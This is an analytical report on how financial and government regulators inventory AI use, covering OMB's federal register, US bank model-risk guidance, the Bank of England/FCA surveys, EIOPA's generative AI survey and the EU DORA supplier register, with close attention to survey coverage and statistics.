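# Regulators' inventories of AI use: what they count, what they miss, and what oversight can rest on them

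## What a regulator's AI inventory is and what it is for

An AI inventory is a list of the AI systems or uses in an organisation or sector that an overseer compiles or has others compile. Financial supervisors, insurance regulators, health agencies and central government offices now ask for such lists. Some send a questionnaire every year or two, some expect each firm to keep its own list ready for inspection, and some publish every entry online.

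No supervisor can examine AI that it does not know exists. An examiner reviewing a bank's lending, for example, can read the loan files, the credit policy and the complaints. But if a vendor's tool ranked the applicants before any loan officer saw them, the files may not show it, and the examiner may never ask about the tool unless someone at the bank mentions it. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026), which drew on a survey of 628 firms, AI vendors and financial authorities, concluded that regulators do not have a clear view of which uses of AI the industry is pursuing.

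Three terms recur in discussions of these inventories. A use case is one purpose for which an organisation uses AI. A bank that licenses one chatbot and uses it both to draft letters and to sort complaints has one product and two use cases, so a regulator that counts products and a regulator that counts use cases will report different totals for the same bank. Coverage is the share of the relevant organisations, and of their AI uses, that an inventory captures. If 80% of firms reply and each lists half of its AI uses, the inventory captures roughly 40% of all uses, assuming the firms are of similar size. A self-report is information that an organisation supplies about itself and that its overseer has not checked. Most inventories begin as self-reports, and many remain unchecked.

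### Four instruments

People use the word "inventory" for four rather different things.

Some inventories are surveys. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise UK financial firms, ask firms about their AI and publish the answers as percentages. The percentages show how common AI is in, say, insurance, but not whether a particular insurer uses it to set prices.

Another kind of inventory is the list that each firm keeps for itself and shows to its examiner. Large US banks have long kept such lists of their mathematical models. A list can be very detailed, since only the bank and its supervisor will read it. But it doesn't show how many other banks rely on the same product, unless the supervisor gathers the lists and compares them.

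A public register has a separate entry for each AI system or use and is open to anyone. One example is the *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the US federal budget and oversees how agencies are run. The inventory combines lists of AI uses from across the federal government.

A regulator that licenses products can publish a list of those it has allowed onto the market, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices that contain AI. The entries come from the regulator's own files, so they depend much less on what users choose to disclose. The list shows which devices a hospital may buy, but not which hospitals have bought them or whether any doctor has used them.

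### How an overseer makes one

An inventory starts with the legal power to require answers. US bank supervisors can already inspect a bank's records, so they don't need a special AI law. OMB relies on a 2020 executive order and a later statute, the Advancing American AI Act. An overseer without such a power can still run a survey, but firms are free to ignore it, including those with the most to hide.

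The overseer next needs a definition of AI, so that respondents know what to count. Legal systems disagree on that definition. Then the overseer writes the questionnaire. FedScoop, a news site that covers US government technology, reports that the federal inventory asks agencies how far along each use is, whether they built or bought the system, and whether it involves personal information that the agency holds. The overseer also has to decide how small a use can be and still need an entry. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) has agencies report some uses individually and others in consolidated form, on the grounds that so much ordinary commercial software now contains AI that separate entries for every instance would be "impracticable". Agencies must still certify each year that such uses exist. Consolidation is sensible, but it means that the number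 of entries in the register is not the number of uses.

The answers come from the overseen organisation, where somebody has to ask each department. Some uses of AI are likely to be missed at this stage, because a purchasing department may not know that a recent software update added an AI feature, and the staff who use the feature may not think of it as AI.

Somebody should then check the answers. Unlike collecting them, this takes people who can look at the systems themselves. In September 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reported one such check by the inspector general of the US Small Business Administration, the agency's internal watchdog. The inspector general concluded that the agency needed to better classify its "high-impact" uses, the federal label for uses of AI that must meet minimum risk-management practices. Misclassification matters because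 the label determines whether those practices are required.

Not every inventory leads to publication or supervisory action. A firm's own list is not normally published, and a survey may end with a published report but no supervisory action. Under the federal scheme, however, agencies must publish their inventories at least once a year and must stop or pause any high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum practices, according to the National Law Review's summary of the rules.

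These last powers are why OMB belongs with the regulators, although it is not strictly one. It does not license or fine private firms, and the bodies it oversees are part of the same government. But it tells agencies to keep updating their annual inventories and to report as it requests, sets the form of their answers, and sets conditions they must meet to keep using a system. An agency filling in OMB's template is in much the same position as a bank answering its supervisor, and has the same reasons to leave things out. The one real difference is that a bank supervisor can threaten a bank from outside, while OMB has to enforce its rules against colleagues who answer to the same president.

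### What overseers want the lists for

The most immediate purpose of an inventory is to choose whom and what to inspect. Supervisors don't have the staff to examine every system, so they need to rank them, and the ranking depends on what the inventory records. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, tells its examiners that a simple rule-following agent with authority to start payments could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts (OCC, 2026). An inventory that recorded the type of technology but not what each system is allowed to do would rank those two in the wrong order.

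Overseers also want to find out where many firms depend on the same supplier. Each firm knows its own suppliers, but seeing the overlap requires comparing many firms. In the Cambridge survey, 76% of the financial firms that responded used models from OpenAI, and the three largest cloud companies served more than 80% of them. Firms can also depend on one supplier for both cloud services and AI models. Of the firms on Google's cloud, 88% also used Google's AI models, compared with 35% for Microsoft and 23% for Amazon. If one of these companies had an outage, or a flaw in a widely used model, many banks could be disrupted at once, and a supervisor who learned of it bank by bank would be slow to see the pattern. An inventory can show this shared dependence only if firms name their suppliers in it.

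An inventory can also inform rule-making, since a regulator that writes rules before learning how firms use AI might aim them at uses that hardly exist. In April 2026 the US banking agencies announced that they would issue a formal request for information on banks' use of AI. According to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), such a request creates no new duties but lets the agencies gather input before they decide whether to act.

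Finally, inventories inform the public. OMB lists transparency about how agencies use AI as one purpose of its register. This aim can conflict with the others, because an overseer can expect respondents to disclose less when it plans to publish more of what they report. A bank may tell its examiner in confidence how its fraud detection works and where it fails, but it would be foolish to tell the public, because fraudsters could use the information.

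### The ancestor: banks' model inventories

The idea that a firm should keep a list of its algorithms ready for inspection predates the current interest in AI. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC jointly issued guidance on "model risk", the danger of losing money through decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Bankers came to know the guidance as SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve's version. The Federal Reserve defined a model as a kind of quantitative method, a definition that covered credit scores, estimates of trading losses and, in time, much machine learning. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank supervisor, adopted the same guidance in 2017.

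The section on inventories is only two paragraphs long, but it anticipates much of what AI inventories now ask. Banks, the OCC (2011) wrote, should keep information on every model in use, under development or recently retired, and should make one party responsible for a list covering the whole firm. Each entry should give:

- the model's purpose, its actual or expected use, and any restrictions on that use;
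- its inputs, which may include the outputs of other models;
- whether it is working properly, and when the bank last updated it;
- who is responsible for it, when the bank tested it or plans to, and how long it should remain valid.

Under the guidance, a variant of a model counted as a separate model if it needed its own validation (an independent test of whether the model works as intended). The inventory was still the bank's own account of itself, but the bank's internal auditors, who had not written it, were to assess whether it was accurate and complete.

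On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced that guidance with a new text, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), SR 26-2. The new guidance is looser in almost every respect that matters to an inventory. The agencies once wrote that banks "should maintain" the information, but now describe keeping it as "common industry practice". The passage on internal audit does not mention the inventory. The definition of a model now covers only "complex" quantitative methods and excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They state that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

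The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) and the Federal Reserve's letter both exclude generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that carry out steps towards a goal with some independence) from the guidance, on the grounds that they are new and changing fast. Banks are to rely on their own governance for these systems. The guidance therefore left out the kinds of AI that supervisors knew least about. In the Cambridge survey, published the same month, 71% of financial firms were adopting generative AI and 52% were adopting agents.

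Supervisors have since filled part of the gap by publishing materials for examiners. In September 2026, Pape reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) that the umbrella group of the state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, had published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. On 4 November, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners that applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Following a recent executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law called artificial intelligence, not only for systems that outdo people.

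The November framework returns to the inventory, but only as a suggestion. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary for clients, a complete inventory may support a bank's governance of AI, and its entries may link each system's permitted uses to its owner, origin, degree of autonomy and monitoring arrangements. Neither the framework, which sets no requirements for banks, nor the April guidance obliges a bank to list its chatbots and agents. The firm adds that the framework does give banks an idea of what examiners might consider. A bank that expects to be asked for an inventory therefore has a reason to prepare one.

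### How many financial authorities collect data on AI use

The Cambridge survey, run with partners including the International Monetary Fund and the Bank for International Settlements, provides the best count of what authorities do worldwide. It included 130 central banks and other financial regulators, about 120 of which answered a question on the data they collect about AI.

| Subject | Collect data now | Plan to within two years | Neither |
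|---|---|---|---|
| How widely firms use AI, and in what ways | 24% | 34% | 43% |
| Dependence on outside AI suppliers | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| Model risk, data quality and governance | 16% | 41% | 43% |
| AI-related cyber risks and defences | 13% | 43% | 44% |
| Indirect indicators of AI use | 12% | 28% | 59% |
| Fraud and disinformation that use AI | 9% | 42% | 50% |
| Discrimination, exclusion or systemic bias | 5% | 36% | 59% |
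| AI-driven correlations between markets | 5% | 37% | 57% |

Twenty-eight authorities collected data on the most basic question, whether firms use AI and for what, while 51 neither did so nor planned to. Few regulators collected data on some of the risks that widely concerned them. Half put algorithmic bias among their top five risks, but six authorities collected data on it. The gap was smaller but still large for critical outside suppliers: 43% of regulators were concerned about them, and 18% gathered data that would identify them.

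The 24% is probably too high for the world as a whole. Authorities chose whether to take part, and one that already works on AI has more reason to fill in a long questionnaire about it. The regulators' answers are also self-reports. The question sorted answers by subject rather than by collection method, so a "yes" could mean a yearly questionnaire to every bank in the country or a few questions to a dozen of them. Only the row on indirect indicators gives any hint of method. It covers the 12% of authorities that infer AI use from other signs, which might include firms' job advertisements or technology spending.

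## The Bank of England and FCA surveys of UK financial firms

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed UK financial firms about AI in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. The latest report, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October.

The survey was voluntary, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's note published while the survey was open. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), an article on a technology news site, reports 196 responses from banks, insurers, investment firms and others. Of these firms, 105 completed the full survey, which had detailed questions about AI agents. The other 91 answered fewer questions.

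The survey's percentages have different denominators, so readers need to know which one applies to each figure. DIGIT attributes the headline figure, that 86% of firms use AI, to "the wider survey", which most likely means all 196 respondents, so 86% would be about 169 firms. The figures on agents come from the 105. Several others are shares of AI systems rather than of firms, and those depend heavily on the few firms with the most systems. The regulators presented the results as evidence about the participating firms, not as a comprehensive picture.

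### Agents at four levels of autonomy

The regulators asked how much independence firms gave their AI agents, using a scale of four levels.

| What the agent may do | Share of the 105 firms | Firms, worked out from the share |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support: it informs a decision that a person makes | 80% | 84 |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Conditional autonomy: it acts, but needs human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
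| Broad autonomy: it starts and carries out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

The shares add up to 150%, so a firm could report agents at several levels. Each share is a percentage of firms, so a bank with one conditionally autonomous agent counts the same in the third row as a bank with five hundred. The 2% in the last row represents two firms, and one more would have raised the published figure to 3%. Those two firms might run a handful of broadly autonomous agents or thousands, so the figure does not show what share of the agents in UK finance have broad autonomy.

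The 80% also needs care because many people would call an agent that only supports decisions an assistant. The same share of firms had any agent at all, so practically every firm with an agent had one of this kind. In *An agentic bank?*, published on the trade site Risk.net in October, Alexander and Xiao (2026) warned that claims of AI adoption deserve scepticism while the terms lack a clear definition. The share of firms with agents that can act is between 46% and 70%, depending on how much the last three rows overlap.

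The 105 firms may also be keener on AI than the rest, since a firm with little AI has less reason to complete a long questionnaire about it. The share of all 196 respondents with agents would be 43% if none of the other 91 had one, and 89% if all of them did.

Firms mostly used agents for office productivity and for writing code. About 16% had agents that communicated automatically with customers, and 34% either had them or planned to deploy them within the next year. DIGIT reports that no more than 9% used or planned to use agents for sensitive activities such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) draws the same contrast between wide use of AI and reluctance to let it trade.

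### Dependence on outside suppliers

The regulators also asked how many AI systems were third-party implementations, meaning an outside company supplied them, and how many had high materiality. Materiality is a firm's own rating of how much a use of AI matters, based on things like how many customers it affects or how important it is to the firm's finances. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, compared the results with those of 2024, when the regulators counted use cases rather than systems.

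| Measure | 2024 | 2026 | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party implementations | 33% | 39% | All use cases (2024) or systems (2026) |
| High materiality | 16% | 7% | All use cases or systems |
| Third-party implementations among those with high materiality | 35% | 53% | High-materiality use cases or systems |
| Operations and IT | 22% | 31% | All use cases or systems |

The number of high-materiality systems rose, Wraight notes, so the fall in their share from 16% to 7% does not mean that firms retreated from important uses. For the share to fall while the number rose, the total must have grown to more than 2.3 times its 2024 level (16 divided by 7). Some of that growth probably reflects the larger number of respondents. The rest appears to come from many minor tools, which fits the growth in operations and IT.

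The table suggests that third-party AI moved into more important work. Of every 100 systems in 2026, 39 came from third parties, and about 3.7 were both third-party and of high materiality (53% of the 7 rated high). Firms therefore rated roughly one in ten third-party systems as high, against about one in twenty of the systems they had built themselves. In 2024 they had rated 16% of third-party use cases as high, the same share as for use cases overall. The difference in 2026 could also arise if firms now list many more small tools that their own staff built, since that would lower the in-house rate even if nobody bought anything important from outside.

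A few firms dominate all of these figures. Almost half of firms reported ten or fewer systems, while the ten firms with the most accounted for 43% of the total. If, for example, 30% of those ten firms' systems and 46% of other firms' systems came from third parties, the overall share would be the published 39%. If the ten then raised their share to 50%, the overall share would rise to about 48% without any change at the other firms, so a supervisor worried about small building societies would learn almost nothing from the overall figure.

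The third-party share probably also understates dependence on outside AI. In 2024 the regulators counted a use case as third-party when an outside company carried out most of the development or deployment. A bank that writes its own complaint-sorting software around a rented language model could fairly answer "in-house". DIGIT reports that generative AI made up 56% of systems in 2026. Only 39% were third-party, so at least 17% of all systems were generative but not third-party. Few financial firms train large generative models, so most of those systems probably run on a model another company made.

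Firms report knowing much less about the AI systems they buy than about those they build. Wraight reports that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of systems they had developed, while 24% claimed it of third-party systems. For third-party systems, 81% relied on assurances and contracts from the vendor. The 24% and the 81% add up to more than 100%, so some firms had both deep knowledge and vendor assurances. Wraight does not say whether "respondents" means the 105 or the 196. Firms rated their own knowledge, and they have some reason to overstate it to their supervisor.

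Among the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but ongoing monitoring, periodic system reviews and leakage testing were each reported by only around half. Writing a policy is easier than monitoring a system that another company controls. When the regulators asked what firms found hard, 54% chose applying model risk management principles to vendors' models.

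The surveys give only totals for the suppliers that firms depend on. In 2024 the regulators asked each firm to name its top three providers of cloud computing, of models and of data, and added up the answers. The three most-named cloud companies took 73% of all mentions, and the three most-named model providers took 44%, up from 18% in 2022. In 2026 the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported. These figures are shares of mentions or relationships, not of spending or firms, so they can't be compared with the Cambridge finding that 76% of financial firms use OpenAI's models. The totals also give the same weight to a firm that uses a cloud company for one minor tool as to a firm that could not operate without it.

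### The earlier editions

The first report appeared on 16 October 2019, according to *The AI Revolution*, a history of UK AI policy by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Like the 2022 report that followed, it covered machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In 2022, 58% of responding firms used machine learning, another 14% planned to, and 17% of use cases were third-party implementations.

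In 2024 the regulators changed the subject of the survey from machine learning to artificial intelligence and added questions on generative AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), published in November, defined AI as the simulation of human intelligence by machines, including computer systems that can learn, decide, solve problems or do other tasks that once needed human intelligence. This definition is broad enough to cover much old software, and some firms listed linear models, a statistical technique that long predates talk of AI in banking. The most common type of model, at 32% of use cases, was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and works well for tasks like scoring loan applicants.

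The regulators received 118 responses in 2024. Of the firms that responded, 75% used AI and a further 10% planned to within three years. The median number of use cases was nine, but it was 39 for large UK banks and 49 for large international ones. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie chatbots, accounted for 17% of use cases. Comparing that with the 56% for generative AI in 2026 gives a rough sense of how fast the technology spread, though the categories differ.

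The best-known finding from 2024 is that 46% of firms had only "partial understanding" of the AI they use. The report's summary describes this as a share of "respondent firms", but the body of the report gives it as a share of firms that used AI or planned to within three years, which were 85% of respondents. As a share of all 118 firms, it would be about 39%. Another 34% of the same group claimed "complete understanding". The regulators attributed the partial understanding largely to third-party models, and the answers to separate questions about in-house and third-party systems in 2026 support that explanation.

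The 2024 edition found that 2% of use cases had fully autonomous decision-making, and the 2026 edition found that 2% of firms had broadly autonomous agents. Because these figures measure different things, they are not evidence that autonomy stayed the same over the two years.

### Whether the trend is real

The surveys put AI adoption at 58% in 2022, 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026. In 2026 the regulators cautioned, according to DIGIT, that differences in respondents and survey scope limit direct comparison. The 2024 report had presented its figure simply as an increase on 2022.

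Sampling error is one problem, and the easiest to calculate. If the regulators had drawn firms at random, the usual 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n the number of firms. For 75% of 118 firms, the margin is about 8 points either way, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 83%. For 86% of 196 firms, it is about 5 points. The margin on the 11-point rise between the two editions is about 9 points, so the real rise could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 points. The formula is unreliable for very small shares, but an exact calculation for two firms out of 105 gives a range of about 0.2% to 7%.

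These margins are too narrow, because the firms were not a random sample. UK banks supplied 50 of the 118 responses in 2024, far more than their share of the thousands of firms that the FCA regulates. The 2024 report does not give the number of firms invited, so readers cannot calculate the response rate from it. Suppose the regulators had invited 236 firms and half had not responded. If 40% of the non-respondents used AI, the true share among those invited would be under 58%, well outside the 8-point margin. More respondents of the same kind would narrow the margin without reducing this error. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a UK government survey from early 2025 that found only 21% adoption in finance and real estate.

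Secondhand accounts usually omit such warnings. For example, A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI*, a law firm's summary of a report by MPs, describes 75% of 118 respondents as "over 75% of UK financial services firms".

A change in the mix of respondents can also create an apparent trend. In 2024, about 89 of the 118 firms (75%) used AI. The share was 95% among the 19 insurers (18 firms) and 94% among the 18 international banks (17 firms), but only about two-thirds among the remaining 81 firms. If a repeat survey a week later had drawn twice as many replies from insurers and international banks, with the same rates of use, measured adoption would have risen to 80% without any firm changing its use of AI. The regulators could remove most of this effect by reporting separately on firms that answered both editions, or by giving each sector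 a fixed weight.

The two surveys may also have counted different things. The 2024 report counted use cases, although it sometimes called them models or applications. Both DIGIT and Wraight give the 2026 results in "AI systems". It is unclear whether the questionnaire changed or only the terminology. If the questionnaire changed, a bank that uses one chatbot for two purposes would have counted it twice in 2024 and once in 2026. The surveys would then understate the growth in the total. They might also understate the rise in the third-party share, because products that serve many purposes tend to be general-purpose ones from outside suppliers, and counting each of them only once reduces their share of the total.

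It seems safe to say that more UK financial firms use AI than in 2022, because only a very unusual set of respondents could otherwise produce a 28-point rise. The size of the rise between any two editions is not a sound basis for policy. The growth of third-party AI in high-materiality work is less certain than the growth in adoption, because ten firms could account for much of the third-party increase.

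### What the authorities did with the results

At least one policy drew directly on a survey. Financial Institutions News' *BoE and PRA respond on AI in financial services* summarises a letter to ministers from the Bank and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises individual banks and insurers. Respondents in 2022 had seen no particular regulatory barriers to safe use of AI in the UK, but they worried about third-party models and data, and about how regulators abroad would react. According to the letter, the authorities therefore deliberately took such factors into account in their 2023 principles on model risk management for banks, even though the principles apply to any technology. In April 2026, by contrast, the US agencies left generative AI and agents out of their equivalent guidance. Third-party models remain a problem in the UK, where more than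 half of respondents in 2026 found it hard to apply such principles to them.

At a UK Parliament hearing, the Bank's Tom Mutton also referred to the joint survey and then described the Bank's concerns, including how well managers understand the models they use, perhaps particularly those from third parties.

Maddock-Jones reports in *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets* that the Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises the finance ministry and the financial regulators, concluded that the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA were exposing the public and the financial system to "potentially serious harm" through their positions on AI. The committee thought firms had too little practical clarity about what the rules required of them. It described the authorities' approach as "wait-and-see", according to A&O Shearman.

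The Treasury and the regulators replied in April 2026 that existing rules already require firms to manage the risks of AI, and said they continually review their own approach, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* cited the survey as a source of "crucial ongoing insight", along with a consortium of public and private bodies whose work includes studying the concentration of model providers. The Bank also planned to make AI a priority in its supervisors' conversations with firms during 2026, according to JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services*.

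A survey every two years is a rather weak defence against the charge that regulators are taking a wait-and-see approach. The 2024 survey asked how far AI automated decisions but had no scale for agents. By the time the regulators published such a scale, four-fifths of the firms that completed the full survey already had agents. The two-year gap clearly makes it harder for questions about autonomy and suppliers to keep up with the most capable models, though they might not keep up even if the surveys were more frequent.

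The committee also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026. Financial regulators can oversee a designated supplier directly; otherwise, they can only tell banks to manage their suppliers well. In April, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the committee had criticised the Treasury for not committing to this. The Treasury has since designated the relevant arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Wraight reports that oversight was due to start on 13 July, more than three months before the 2026 survey results came out.

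All four are cloud providers. Google and Microsoft also supply AI models, but the list includes no company whose main business is making them, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Firms remain responsible for checking their own suppliers, and they expect that to get harder. Among respondents, 40% rated critical dependence on third parties a high or severe concern at the time, and 63% expected it to be one within three years.

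The FCA's guidance to firms has drawn more on other sources than on the survey. In October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice, which A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* had told clients to expect after the FCA's review of AI in retail finance. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) takes its examples from talks with industry, from supervision and from schemes in which firms test AI with the regulator's help. A supervisor who has watched a bank test a chatbot can describe what went wrong, which survey percentages don't show. On 19 November the FCA (2026) launched an online collection of real examples of AI adoption to help firms spot trends and opportunities. On 24 November it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects of firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy agents.

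The Bank is concerned with the financial system as a whole. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, its Financial Policy Committee wrote that cyber and operational risks were becoming a more prominent threat to stability because agents and openly available models were growing more sophisticated, and that common technologies and providers were making firms more interconnected. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee judged that firms still make limited use of agents in functions the financial system depends on, and called for safeguards to grow with agents' authority. This is consistent with the survey, in which no more than 9% of firms expected to let agents execute trades or start payments within the next year. It is less clear whether the committee based its judgement on the survey, because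 Business Quarter reports both without linking them.

The committee also examined the risk that AI agents at different firms might respond to the same information in the same way and move deposits or investments faster than anyone could react, even if each agent did what its owner intended. No questionnaire to individual firms could measure this, however truthfully they answered. To study the risk, the Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, which places AI agents in simulated markets as portfolio managers and examines how they trade.

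## The EU's survey of insurers and its register of technology suppliers

EU authorities have two sources of information that together cover much of what the UK regulators ask in one survey. In 2025 the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national insurance supervisors in the EU, sent some insurers a questionnaire about generative AI. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and most other financial firms to keep a register of every contract they have with an outside technology supplier, but the register has no field for AI.

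### The survey and its results

EIOPA ran the survey from 15 May to 15 July 2025. National supervisors passed it on to insurers, and any insurer could also fill it in online. The announcement invited firms to answer but did not mention any obligation. EIOPA (2025) limited the survey to generative AI to keep the exercise simple and because of the technology's "unique characteristics". That limit avoided a problem UK regulators had in 2024, when some firms listed decades-old statistical techniques as AI. But it left out the older machine learning that insurers use to set prices and detect fraud, which may matter more to customers than a tool that drafts emails.

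On 2 February 2026, EIOPA (2026) published the results of its survey, which 347 insurers in 25 countries answered. Some figures below come from two summaries of the full report, iason's *EIOPA Survey on Generative AI Shows Swift But Cautious Adoption* (2026) and DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026).

| Measure | Result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI | 65% | Insurers that responded |
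| Plan to within three years | 23% | Insurers that responded |
| Have a dedicated AI policy | 49% | Insurers that responded |
| Internal uses, such as extracting data from invoices | 64% | 957 use cases |
| Customer-facing uses, such as chatbots | 36% | 957 use cases |
| AI agents | 9% (84) | 957 use cases |

The 65% includes insurers that were only experimenting. According to EIOPA, most insurers were still at the proof-of-concept stage, testing whether a tool works before relying on it. If "most" refers to the insurers that used generative AI, fewer than a third of all respondents had moved beyond trials.

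DLA Piper reports 49 customer-facing agents and 35 in the back office, which is about 14% of customer-facing uses and 6% of internal ones. Most of these agents were at an early stage, but a few insurers already used chatbots to answer questions about claims.

The share of insurers with an AI policy had doubled from about a quarter in 2023. The 2023 figure probably comes from EIOPA's wider survey of digital technology that year, so some of the change may reflect a different set of respondents. *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (Mitton and Smith, 2026) puts the share at almost 70% among insurers that used generative AI. About 226 respondents were using or testing the technology, so roughly 70 of them had no dedicated policy for it. They may have covered it in their general rules on data or outsourcing. DLA Piper adds that far fewer insurers had gone beyond a policy to comprehensive governance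 of AI.

Insurers also told EIOPA that they relied heavily on outside suppliers. They usually bought finished products for general office work. For work in which they hoped to beat competitors, they built their own applications on models that other companies had trained or that anyone could download. As in the UK, a system built in-house can therefore still depend on another company's model. 38% of respondents gave a model access to their own documents when it answered a question (retrieval-augmented generation), 21% trained an existing model further on their own data, and 27% used models without doing either.

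### Coverage by premiums and by number of firms

The 347 insurers wrote an estimated 80% of gross premiums in the EU, according to iason. Gross premiums are what customers pay before the insurer passes any risk on to other companies. The survey's coverage is very good by this measure but much lower by number of firms.

The two measures differ because a few insurers are very large. In a market of 100 insurers where the ten largest each write 8% of premiums, a survey answered only by those ten would cover 80% of the market by premiums but 10% by number of firms. The EU's insurers number in the low thousands. If there were 2,000, EIOPA's respondents would be about 17% of them.

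The 65% is a share of firms, so the largest insurer in Europe counts the same as a small local mutual. The 80% is therefore weak evidence that 65% of all EU insurers use generative AI. With 2,000 insurers, the true share could in principle be anywhere from 11%, if no other insurer used it, to 94%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but smaller insurers may well use it less, and the survey has few answers from them if its respondents were mostly large.

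High coverage by premiums would be much more useful if EIOPA also weighted the results by premiums. Suppose the insurers using generative AI wrote three-quarters of the respondents' premiums. They would then write 60% of the whole market's premiums, and since the missing insurers write only 20%, the true share would be between 60% and 80%. That would be a good estimate of how much of Europe's insurance comes from companies that use the technology. A supervisor would still have to count firms to find out how many small insurers need help with it.

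Neither measure shows whether an insurer listed all its AI uses. An insurer that writes 5% of premiums adds the full 5% to the survey's coverage by premiums even if it reports only one of its twenty AI tools.

Coverage may also vary widely between countries. The ten biggest life insurers in Germany write less than half of the country's life premiums, according to the *European Insurance Overview 2025*, so answers from all ten would still leave out most of that market. In a small country, answers from three dominant insurers might cover 80% of the market. At least five of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area, which includes the EU, had no insurer in the results.

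### What firms enter in the DORA register

DORA requires each firm to keep its register up to date, and a group of companies must also keep one for the whole group, as A&O Shearman's *Implementing Regulation on Standard Templates for the Register of Information* (2024) explains. Firms submit their registers, which are not public, to national supervisors, who pass them on to three EU authorities: EIOPA, the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA).

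The register is a set of linked tables. One lists contracts, another suppliers, and a third the firm's business functions, such as lending or payments. The firm states whether each function is "critical or important", which broadly means that its failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, services or compliance with the law. Projective Group, a consultancy, notes that the firm also records when it last made that judgement, how quickly it would need to restore the function and how much harm a disruption would do.

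Another table links the others. It needs a separate row for each combination of service and function, according to Google Cloud's customer guide to the register. A contract for three services that each support four functions could therefore take twelve rows. In each row, the firm picks the type of service from a fixed list of 19 codes, which covers telephone networks, hardware, data analysis and three kinds of cloud service but has no code for AI.

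Firms have not always been sure what counts as a technology service. *EU's final ITS version extends the scope of ICT services*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, argues that the final templates widened the term, creating more work for firms and suppliers. In *Register of ICT Services*, a question published by the EBA, a law firm asked whether facilities with no data or digital element could be left out.

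### A language model in a cloud contract

Suppose a bank stores its data with a cloud company and, under the same contract, rents access to a language model that another company developed. The bank uses the model to draft each credit assessment, and a loan officer reads the draft. The bank would fill in the register roughly as follows.

| Part of the register | What the bank enters | What a supervisor would still not know |
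|---|---|---|
| Contract | The cloud company's name and identifier, the dates, the yearly cost | How much of the cost is for the model |
| Service | A code for a cloud platform or for cloud software | That the service is a language model, and which one |
| Function | Lending, rated critical, with a recovery time | That the model drafts credit assessments |
| Data | Where the supplier stores and processes data, and how sensitive the data are | Whether the model receives applicants' files |
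| Supply chain | The cloud company at rank 1, relevant subcontractors below it | Possibly the name of the model's developer |
| Assessment | How easily the bank could replace the supplier, and whether it has an exit plan | How often the drafts are wrong, and whether loan officers correct them |

If the bank already used the same type of cloud service for lending under this contract, adding the model would not create a new row. A supervisor comparing this year's register with last year's might see only a higher yearly cost, even though a language model had begun to draft the bank's credit assessments.

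Whether the developer appears in the register depends on how the bank reads the rules on subcontractors, so two banks with identical arrangements might give different answers. A register template from Orbiq, a compliance software company, assigns rank 1 to the direct supplier and rank 2 and below to subcontractors that "effectively underpin" the service. The developer may count as a subcontractor if it runs the model itself. But if the cloud company runs the model on its own machines under a licence, the bank could reasonably conclude that the developer does not.

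If the bank had signed a contract directly with the developer, the developer's name would appear at rank 1. The service would probably still be listed under the same code as rented payroll software, so a supervisor would have to recognise the name to know that AI was involved. If the bank had downloaded a free model and run it on its own computers, the model would not appear in the register because there would be no contract for it.

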